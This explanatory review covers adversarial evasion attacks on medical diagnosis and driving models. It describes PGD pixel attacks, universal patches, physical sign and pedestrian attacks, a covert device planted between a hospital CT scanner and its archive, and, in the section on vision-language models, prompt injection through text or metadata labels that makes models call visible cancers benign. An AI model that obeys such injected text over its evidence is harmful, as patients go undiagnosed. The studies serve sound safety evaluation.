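# Adversarial evasion attacks on medical diagnosis and autonomous driving: safety stakes and the cost of robustness

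## What an evasion attack is and how robustness is measured

An evasion attack deliberately changes the input of an already trained machine-learning model to make it give a wrong output. The input might be a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a frame from a car's camera, and the altered image often looks unchanged to a person. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks, the models behind most modern image recognition.

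A wrong output can lead to a missed tumour or a needless operation in medical diagnosis, or to a car failing to stop in automated driving. The most widely studied defence, adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs), usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Whether the added robustness justifies this loss of accuracy depends on how likely and how harmful the attacks are, and on how well anyone can measure resistance to them.

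### Evasion and its neighbours

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, numbered AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Evasion attacks happen after training. The attacker controls the input and targets the system's integrity, meaning that the system keeps running but gives the wrong answer.

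In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters, before a hospital or carmaker starts to use the model. Model theft, which the taxonomy calls model extraction, means sending a model many queries and reconstructing its design or parameters from the answers. The theft itself doesn't cause a wrong diagnosis, but the thief can use the copy to prepare evasion attacks. The taxonomy excludes ordinary hacking, such as breaking into a hospital's image archive, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity. One incident can involve both hacking and evasion, as when an intruder breaks into the archive and alters a scan so that a diagnostic model misreads it.

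In the narrow sense, evasion means changing the numbers that enter the model. From here on, the word also covers manipulating a sensor at the time of use. For example, firing a laser at a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with pulses of light, is evasion even though the attacker never touches a file. This usage is consistent with the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, who class lidar data with images and treat attacks in the physical world as a form of evasion.

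Evasion attacks can be mathematically simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Investigators found 100 evasion attempts among them, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. The prominent real-world cases in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy come from face recognition, phishing and malware, not from medicine or driving.

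### The attacker's problem as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. For a limit on the change to each pixel, it reads:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds δ (delta), a list with one small change for each pixel. θ (theta) is the model's parameters, which training has already fixed. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. It is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and large when it gives that label almost none. The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single pixel, and ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. Ordinary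 digital images store brightness in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker brighten or darken each pixel by at most four steps.

An attacker who solves this problem accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular answer, such as "benign", and raises the probability of that label instead.

Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the quickest method, the gradient-sign step. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss and how steeply the loss would rise. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction, regardless of the steepness.

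Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, the attacker recalculates the gradient, because the best direction may have changed, and moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to its limit. Despite the name, the attack increases the loss. Attackers often repeat the procedure from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is good for the networks they tested, but PGD fails badly on some others.

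### How invisible changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain how a change of four brightness steps out of 255 can overturn a confident answer. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A positive total means one label and a negative total means the other. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε, in whichever direction moves the total toward the wrong label, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

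A hypothetical classifier for grey skin images of 100 × 100 pixels (n = 10,000) has weights that are all either +0.02 or −0.02. It gives one image a score of +2.0, which corresponds to an 88% probability of "malignant" on the usual logistic scale. The attacker's budget is 4/255, so each pixel can change by at most about 0.0157, or 1.6% of the brightness range. Darkening a pixel with a positive weight by that amount, or brightening one with a negative weight, lowers the score by 0.0157 × 0.02, roughly 0.0003. One such change barely affects the score, but changing all 10,000 pixels lowers it by 3.14, to −1.14. The probability of malignancy falls to 24%, and the classifier now labels the image "benign".

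Random noise of the same size barely changes the total, because some pixels push it up and others push it down. The typical net shift is about 0.03, a hundredth of the attacker's. A model can therefore classify grainy scans accurately and still fail under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The attack needed a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. Changes that large are visible, though people can still read the digits easily. The budget had to be large because the images had only 784 pixels, and with fewer pixels, each one has to change more.

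It is less clear how far the same sum explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave almost linearly around any given image, and their one-step attack did fool them. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments that contradict this assumption. The networks tested were markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The accumulation of small changes therefore probably explains only part of the vulnerability of the models that hospitals and carmakers use, although it fully explains that of linear models.

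### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters, which the attacker needs to calculate a gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no knowledge of the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be labels alone or include confidence scores. The attacker can use repeated queries instead of the gradient, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its parameters.

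In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, computes an attack on it and then uses that attack on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, but it is usually less effective than attacking the target directly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, one network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by adversarial training kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

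Evaluators deliberately assume white-box access, which is more than a criminal is likely to have, to test against the worst case. For the same reason, they design adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the defence being tested. The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget make up the threat model, and a robustness figure means little without one.

### From files to objects

A digital attack alters the data after the sensor has recorded it, which gives the attacker exact control of every pixel. A physical attack alters the scene or the light that reaches the sensor. *SwitchPatch* (2025) lists examples that include graffiti-like patches on traffic signs, laser beams, and phantom images that appear for a split second in front of commercial driver-assistance systems. In a physical attack, the attacker controls the object but not the distance, angle, weather or camera.

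In 2017, changes in distance and angle looked like a serious obstacle to physical attacks. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), printed stop signs fooled a detector only from certain distances and angles, and the attacks failed more often as the camera moved away. Lu, Sibai and colleagues then tested signs from another group that had reported success, and two standard detectors recognised them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). The other group had cropped each photograph to the sign and resized it before classifying it, which removed most of the effect of distance and angle.

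Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round the obstacle by simulating many views of an object, with different rotations, distances, lighting, camera noise and printing errors, and searching for a single pattern that works on average across them. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

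The turtle experiment showed that physical attacks can survive a change of viewpoint. But an attack that has to work under a wider range of conditions needs a larger change to the object, so robust physical attacks tend to be easier to see. The experiment also used a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture. A vehicle needs a detector, which has to find objects in a scene before naming them. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors as harder to attack because the attack must succeed in many candidate boxes at different scales.

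Researchers have since fooled detectors too, and the distance at which an attack works is key to judging its danger. In the physical tests of *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a person wore a printed patch 24 cm square, and the researchers ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. A car travelling at normal town speed can't stop within that distance whether or not it detects the pedestrian, so success at such close range is weak evidence about the danger on a street.

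### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. If even one of billions of permitted changes causes an error, the input counts as misclassified.

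Checking every permitted change to an input is computationally infeasible for networks of any useful size, so evaluators run attacks and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might succeed where these failed, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure.

Measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested a defended model whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%. An improved version of PGD seemed to have almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 89.5%, but the same procedure with a different loss function reduced it to zero. One known cause of such failures is a model that gives the correct label a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero,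 so PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would stop getting misled in this way. It is a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the usual loss
- the same version of PGD with a loss that doesn't depend on how confident the model is
- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label
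- Square Attack, a black-box method that searches at random and needs no gradients

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs where the earlier ones failed, and the model counts as robust on an input only if all four fail. There are no settings to tune, so an evaluator can't weaken the test by choosing them badly. On 49 defended models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test, and an adaptive attack may still lower robust accuracy further.

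It remains the accepted standard measure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the model classifies 9,360 correctly without an attack and 7,528 with one.

Such figures need careful interpretation outside the laboratory. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so strong that even simple detection methods catch nearly all of them, and the attack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. Both findings make AutoAttack results an unreliable guide to robustness on large medical scans. A limit on each pixel also does not describe a sticker, which can change a few pixels by any amount and leave the rest unchanged. Croce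 and colleagues themselves call resistance to small, bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

### Measures for a clinic and stages in a vehicle

Accuracy is a crude measure for a diagnostic tool because it combines missed cases and false alarms into one number. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a cancer, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds 90 of the cancers, raises 45 false alarms and is right for 94.5% of patients. If an attacker then hides half of the cancers the tool would have found, accuracy falls only to 90%, while sensitivity falls to 45%.

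In a self-driving vehicle, the model's output feeds into later stages of the driving system. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions, and usually tracks them from one frame to the next. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts that choice into steering, braking and acceleration.

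An error in perception does not always reach the end of this chain. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), five attacks on stop-sign detection succeeded about 45% of the time on average against the detector alone. In systems that worked well without an attack, none of the five made the vehicle run a stop sign at the usual speeds for such roads, because the tracking step always registered the sign before the vehicle reached its minimum braking distance.

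## How altered images and hidden text produce wrong diagnoses

A diagnostic model often gets just one image of a patient. If an attacker alters that image, no later stage of the software corrects the answer, so only a doctor who examines the patient or the image can catch the mistake. A car's camera, by contrast, records a stop sign in dozens of frames, so a tracking step can make up for a few that the detector misreads.

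An attacker can make an image classifier give a wrong diagnosis by slightly changing an image's pixel values. Adding words can do the same to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and answers in text.

### Retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images

Experiments on medical images began in earnest in 2018, when researchers at Harvard Medical School and MIT circulated the first version of *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019). They built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. The first used photographs of the back of the eye to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) serious enough to refer to a specialist. The second detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in magnified photographs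 of the skin called dermoscopic images. For each classifier, the researchers took ResNet-50, a network already trained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet, and trained it further on public medical images. They held back 12% of the retinal data and 15% of the chest and skin data for testing.

Finlayson and colleagues ran a pixel attack using 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). It changed each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five brightness steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which was too little for people to see. Their patch attack covered part of the image with a conspicuous pattern. They computed the pattern over the whole training set, at many positions and angles, so that a single patch would work on any image. An attacker could therefore prepare it before the patient arrived. They suggest that someone could fix such a patch to a camera lens, but they tested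 it only digitally.

Finlayson and colleagues ran both attacks as white-box attacks and as transfer attacks computed on a separately trained network of the same design. As a control, they pasted in patches made from ordinary medical images that the model had rated as strong examples of the wrong diagnosis. The table shows the accuracy they measured.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
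| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Pixel attack, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attack, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Patch attack, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch attack, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

An accuracy of 0% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing. Under attack, the models labeled sick patients healthy and healthy patients sick, and with the white-box pixel attack their average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%. In the control, just covering part of a skin image lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. The computed pattern accounts for the rest of the drop.

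The transfer results probably overstate how well an outsider's attack would work, because the attacker in these tests still knew the network's design. Finlayson and colleagues reply that an outsider could often guess the design correctly, because most successful medical classifiers in the literature come from the same small set of ImageNet networks.

In retinal screening, a missed case does more harm than a false alarm because the patient gets no referral and may lose sight that treatment could have saved. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary eye examination. A missed pneumothorax can kill, and a missed melanoma has time to spread. False alarms for these conditions can also cause harm, since a suspected pneumothorax may lead to an unnecessary scan or chest drain and a suspected melanoma to a needless biopsy or operation. An attacker may want the less dangerous error. Finlayson and colleagues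 describe a scenario in which a dishonest dermatologist makes harmless moles look malignant to bill an insurer for surgery.

### Why medical classifiers may be easier to fool, and easier to guard

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, repeated the pixel attacks on the same three tasks but allowed much smaller changes to each pixel. They again used ResNet-50 and white-box access, and tested on 10,644 retinal photographs, 8,383 chest X-rays and 533 skin images. With changes limited to 1/255, a single brightness step, PGD cut accuracy from 91.0% to zero on retinal photographs, from 94.0% to zero on X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on skin images.

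Ma and colleagues overstated the gap when they concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs. They say attacks on everyday photographs often need a perturbation budget above 8/255, but that figure comes from targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen label out of a thousand. The medical images had only two possible labels, so an attack succeeded if it switched the correct label to the other one.

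Researchers have proposed several reasons why medical classifiers might be unusually fragile. One is that the images are uniform, because technicians take them in standard positions and at standard exposures. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attack on them doesn't have to survive the changes of angle and lighting that hampered early attacks on stop signs. That makes an attack simpler to carry out, but it doesn't show that the network is more sensitive. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, review work that bears on sensitivity. According to that work, the backgrounds of medical scans look very much alike and labelled examples are scarce, so the network has to learn small differences from limited data.

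Having few possible diagnoses doesn't seem to explain why medical image models are vulnerable to attack. Ma and colleagues trained chest X-ray models with two, three and four possible answers and attacked each with a single gradient step of size 0.3/255. Accuracy fell to 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0% respectively. The models with more answers were also less accurate before the attack, but that explains only part of the difference.

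Ma and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of medical models mainly to oversized networks. ResNet-50 was designed to distinguish a thousand kinds of object, and a yes-or-no question about a retina needs far less capacity. A network with so much spare capacity can fit its training images with a function that changes steeply around each one, so that some tiny changes to an image raise the loss sharply. When the researchers plotted the loss around individual images, it was steep around the medical ones and nearly flat around the everyday ones. These plots are suggestive, but they cover only selected images. A stronger test would be to train smaller networks on the same tasks and check whether they resist attacks better.

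In the same study, Ma and colleagues had more encouraging results with simple detectors trained to recognise attacked images from the values in one of the network's last layers. These detectors reached an AUC (the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one) above 98% against every attack on all three tasks. On everyday photographs, comparable detectors often score below 80% against some attacks. The researchers' explanation is that the attack disturbs the whole medical image and draws the network's focus away from the lesion to irrelevant tissue, which leaves an unusual pattern of internal values.

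The attacker in these tests did not try to hide from the detector, so the 98% figure is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an adaptive attack. Newer methods also try to remove the traces that detectors look for. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first locates the lesion in a skin or retinal image and then confines all changes to that area.

### Heart tracings

Networks that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) have the same weakness. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity over time, and smartwatches now take simple versions of it. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) attacked a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition for classifying ECGs. The competition data held 8,528 recordings of 9 to 60 seconds each, and the researchers kept about 850 for testing. The network sorted recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation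 (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. Its average accuracy was 88%, excluding the noise class.

Ordinary PGD added small square steps that no heart produces, and clinicians could pick out the altered tracing 95% of the time. Smoothing the change afterwards might have removed the steps, but it could also have weakened the attack, so Han and colleagues built the smoothing into the calculation. Their program averaged the change over neighbouring moments before adding it to the tracing, and PGD searched for a change that would still raise the loss after this averaging.

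This white-box method changed the diagnosis for 74% of the tracings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered tracings with the originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 of them still showed the same class of rhythm. When the specialists were asked which of two tracings was altered, they were right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

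Han and colleagues also tested whether such tracings are rare. They made 1,000 versions of one altered tracing by adding random noise and smoothing the result. The network misclassified all of them.

The dangerous error in this task is missing a case of atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of stroke and heart failure, because a patient whose tracing is classified as normal may go untreated. Han and colleagues always tried to get these tracings classified as normal, but the 74% covers all four classes. Only 758 of the 8,528 recordings showed atrial fibrillation, which implies about 76 in the test set, so the figure depends mostly on other tracings.

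The attack also required control of the recorded data. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), researchers tried to produce a similar effect with hardware that interfered with the signal itself, but succeeded in only 3 to 5 of 40 attempts.

### Cancer scans and two recent audits

The best-known figures for cancer imaging come from *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, by Joel, Umrao and colleagues at Yale (2021). They trained three models to separate cancerous from non-cancerous lesions, using 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans at a single institution. They set aside a third of each collection for testing. All three models used VGG16, an older network designed for everyday photographs.

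The researchers then ran a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.004, or about one brightness step out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 93.6% to 6.4% on MRI. Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment in Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, and got nearly identical results.

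The attack most likely reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. On MRI, the clean and attacked accuracies (93.64% and 6.36%) add up to exactly 100%. The mammogram figures do the same at a budget of 0.006, and the CT figures come within about one point. If the attack did reverse the answers, the lesions that the models got right under attack would be the ones they had got wrong before it, so the remaining accuracy doesn't mean that the models partly resisted. Robust accuracy excludes lesions that a model already gets wrong without an attack, so it was probably close to zero, as in the experiments of Finlayson and Ma.

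Joel and colleagues also compared medical and non-medical images more fairly than Ma and colleagues did, using the same network design and attack for both. At a perturbation budget of 0.004, accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 71.9% on CIFAR-10 pictures and barely changed on handwritten digits. But both collections consist of tiny images, which need a larger budget, so image size may explain part of the difference from medical images.

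Reversing every answer turns each detected cancer into a miss and each cleared lesion into a false alarm. The 2023 study describes missed cancers as the worse outcome because a false alarm at least leads to further tests. However, even before the attack, the CT and mammogram models got about a quarter of cases wrong on test sets with equal numbers of cancerous and non-cancerous lesions, so they poorly represent products in clinical use.

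*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026), an audit, reports a smaller drop in accuracy. Gabriel and Yusuf trained DenseNet121, the network design behind the well-known chest X-ray system CheXNet, to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs. A single-step white-box attack with a budget of 0.021 cut its accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. The study is small, with 600 training images and 150 test images, so the 95% confidence interval for accuracy under attack runs from 54.2% to 69.8%.

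A stronger attack would probably have lowered accuracy much further. When Gabriel and Yusuf doubled the budget, measured accuracy rose slightly, to 64.0%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the single-step attack wasn't finding the worst case. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on skin images was 30% after a single-step attack and 0.4% after PGD.

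Gabriel and Yusuf also argue that scanner calibration and image compression cause changes of similar size, and that clinical systems may therefore already be failing in routine use. Their experiment doesn't support this, because they tested only deliberate changes, and random changes of the same size do far less harm.

The test set had 50 images of each kind. Under attack, the model labelled 24 healthy patients as having non-COVID pneumonia. It missed 14 of the 50 COVID-19 cases, labelling 13 as non-COVID pneumonia and one as healthy. Gabriel and Yusuf find the false alarms most worrying, because unnecessary treatment could overwhelm the small Nigerian clinics they have in mind. A COVID-19 patient misdiagnosed with another pneumonia would still get medical attention, but might not be isolated.

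In another 2026 audit, Hasan and colleagues used 27,558 images to test a compressed model that detects malaria parasites in blood cells with phone-based microscopes. Clean accuracy was 97.9%. White-box PGD reduced it to zero, but accuracy stayed at 81% when the researchers computed the attack on a substitute model and transferred it. This drop is much smaller than in the transfer results of Finlayson and colleagues, and it suggests that white-box figures can greatly overstate what an attacker without access to the model could do. That protection may not last here, because the model is stored on the phone and a determined attacker might copy it. A missed infection is more dangerous than a false alarm, because untreated malaria can kill within days, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary drugs.

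### Words that override the image

Vision-language models can also read text inside an image, and they cannot reliably distinguish the doctor's request from text that someone else has added. Attackers can exploit this weakness through prompt injection, which works as a black-box attack.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) was the first study of such attacks in medicine. The researchers collected images of 18 patients with confirmed and highly visible cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and microscope slides. They then added an instruction to describe the organ but report it as healthy. They put the instruction in the text of the request, in the image itself or in an earlier image in the same conversation. Some versions used tiny or low-contrast lettering that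 a person would easily overlook.

Across 594 attacks, the share of cancers that the models missed rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Low-contrast or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast made the attack much less effective on the two Claude models.

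Every image in the study showed a cancer, so Clusmann and colleagues measured only missed disease, the more harmful error in this setting. They didn't test whether an injected sentence could make a model report cancer in a healthy organ. The 594 attacks also used only 18 images, submitted repeatedly in different versions. Even without an attack, these models, now more than two years old, missed between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious cancers.

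Newer models were at least as easy to mislead, and a single word was enough. In April 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through their public web pages. They submitted dermoscopic images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles, each three times, and asked whether each was benign or malignant, along with other details. In the attacked versions, they labeled every melanoma "benign" and every mole "malign". The label appeared in small type in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with it) or both.

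The models were right 58% to 62% of the time without the added word. Adding it reduced accuracy to zero in seven of the nine combinations of model and attack, and to 0.6% and 1.9% in the other two. Hiding the word in the metadata worked as well as printing it on the image, although Güler and colleagues couldn't determine how the metadata reached the models.

Güler and colleagues gave the models a false label, rather than an instruction as Clusmann and colleagues had. The models evidently treated the label as stronger evidence than the lesion itself, and there was no sign of the error in the rest of the answer. Average accuracy on details such as the patient's sex and the site of the lesion fell by only 1.6 percentage points, and the models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. Asking again didn't expose the error either, because the models repeated the same wrong diagnosis in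 98% to 100% of cases. On the unaltered images, they had contradicted themselves on 15% to 25% of lesions.

Güler and colleagues stress that their result is an upper bound. Their attacker knew the correct diagnosis for each image and always wrote the opposite, which few real attackers could do. The near-zero accuracy measures how completely an added word can control the model's diagnosis, but doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

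The caveat applies less well to missed melanomas. Someone could write "benign" on all 52 images without any medical knowledge. If the word affected the models as reliably as it did in the experiment, they would miss every melanoma and correctly classify every mole. Sensitivity would fall to zero, but accuracy would be 50%, only about ten points below normal. Güler and colleagues note that a missed melanoma is also the more harmful error, because it delays the biopsy and lets the cancer advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas even in the unaltered images.

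The change can also be accidental. Güler and colleagues point out that screenshots from teaching files can contain a diagnosis, and that hospital software can add annotations or carry over descriptive file names from earlier reports. They didn't test such accidental labels, which would often be correct, but a label that was wrong or belonged to another patient could have the same effect as an attack.

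Misleading text can also cause errors on video, especially when it stays on screen. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips of operations and endoscopies, with tasks such as finding polyps, spotting a forgotten sponge and recognising bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four, fell from 80% to 50% accuracy when the text stayed on screen for the whole clip, but only to 71% or 73% when it appeared briefly at the start or end. GPT-o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24% when the text stayed on screen throughout.

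Zhang and colleagues also tested for both missed bleeds and false alarms, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. Text falsely stating that there was no bleeding lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 100% to 77%, and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 100% to 42%. On the other clips, text falsely stating that there was bleeding lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. These percentages are rough because there were so few clips. Missing a bleed is more dangerous during an operation, but a false alarm can also do harm if the surgeon stops to look for an injury that doesn't exist.

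## Who would tamper with medical data, and whether clinicians would notice

In the experiments on diagnostic models, the researchers already had the images and could change them freely. An outsider who wants to alter a patient's scan must first get access to it somewhere between the scanner and the doctor or model that reads it. People who handle the data at work don't face this obstacle, and neither do patients who want to alter their own scans.

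### From the scanner to the screen

A CT scanner sends its images to a computer beside it, typically an ordinary Windows PC. That computer sends them over the hospital's network to a central archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), from which radiologists retrieve them. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) examined where along this route an attacker could tamper with scans. An attacker who controls the archive, or the cable leading into it, can alter every scan that passes through, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can alter only the scans opened on it.

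An outsider might get in over the internet, trick an employee into installing malicious software or walk into the building. A quick search by Mirsky and colleagues found 842 archive servers exposed to the internet. Even an archive without its own internet connection is usually on the hospital's network so that doctors in other departments can view scans. Insiders already have access, and patients sometimes carry their own scans between hospitals on a disc.

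An attacker who wants to draw a tumour into a scan needs only access to the scan. An invisible pixel attack also requires the diagnostic model, or a good substitute, to compute the change. A patch on a camera lens requires access to the camera but not to the network.

Mirsky and colleagues tested one of these routes in a working hospital, with its permission. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the archive. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it from a waiting room about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy to confirm that they could intercept and alter the images, which crossed the network in readable form. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

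The company that supplied the archive software had over 2,000 installations and told the researchers that its customers' hospitals did not encrypt this traffic. The standard image format lets a scanner sign each scan digitally, which would expose later changes, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen an archive use the feature. They tested only one hospital, before 2019, so the result can't show how many hospitals are vulnerable to the same attack today.

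### Fraud and workarounds

Mirsky and colleagues describe attackers who add a tumour to a politician's scan to end a campaign, or who alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones. Both kinds of attacker would have to break in. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues were more concerned about people who submit medical data in the normal course of business. They thought attacks were most likely to begin in billing and insurance.

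Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, while insurers try to reject claims that lack a medical justification. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would start to require a model to confirm some diagnoses before paying. A doctor could then profit by altering an image so that the model wrongly confirmed a diagnosis, without touching the model or the insurer's computers. The researchers cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

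If such a doctor sent in a photograph of someone else's melanoma, the insurer's software could detect the swap. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so the software could recognise a picture that belonged to another patient or that someone had submitted before. Altering pixels in the patient's own photograph leaves those identifying features in place. The doctor could also alter only photographs of borderline moles, where specialists disagree and a human reviewer would struggle to prove the diagnosis wrong.

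Finlayson and colleagues describe motives for other parties too. A drug company could alter chest scans to make tumours appear to shrink during a trial. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy could alter mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify.

Upcoding is the practice of billing for a more serious condition or a costlier service. Crespin (2024), in *Upcoding linked to up to two-thirds of growth in highest-intensity hospital discharges*, found that the increase in upcoding since 2011 was associated with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in five US states in 2019. However, upcoding requires no machine learning. A pixel attack is worth the trouble only when a model decides whether the doctor gets paid, and in 2019 that was still mostly a prediction. The argument is therefore more convincing about who would gain from an attack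 than about whether they would choose this method.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that many of these "attacks" could be honest attempts to correct a model's mistake, which Slee calls workarounds. Slee's example is welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter clients' data in ways that led an automated system to the decision they thought right. Doctors do something similar when rigid insurance rules would deny a patient care. Researchers in a laboratory can tell a workaround from an attack because they know the correct label, but for a borderline mole nobody may know it, so the two can look identical.

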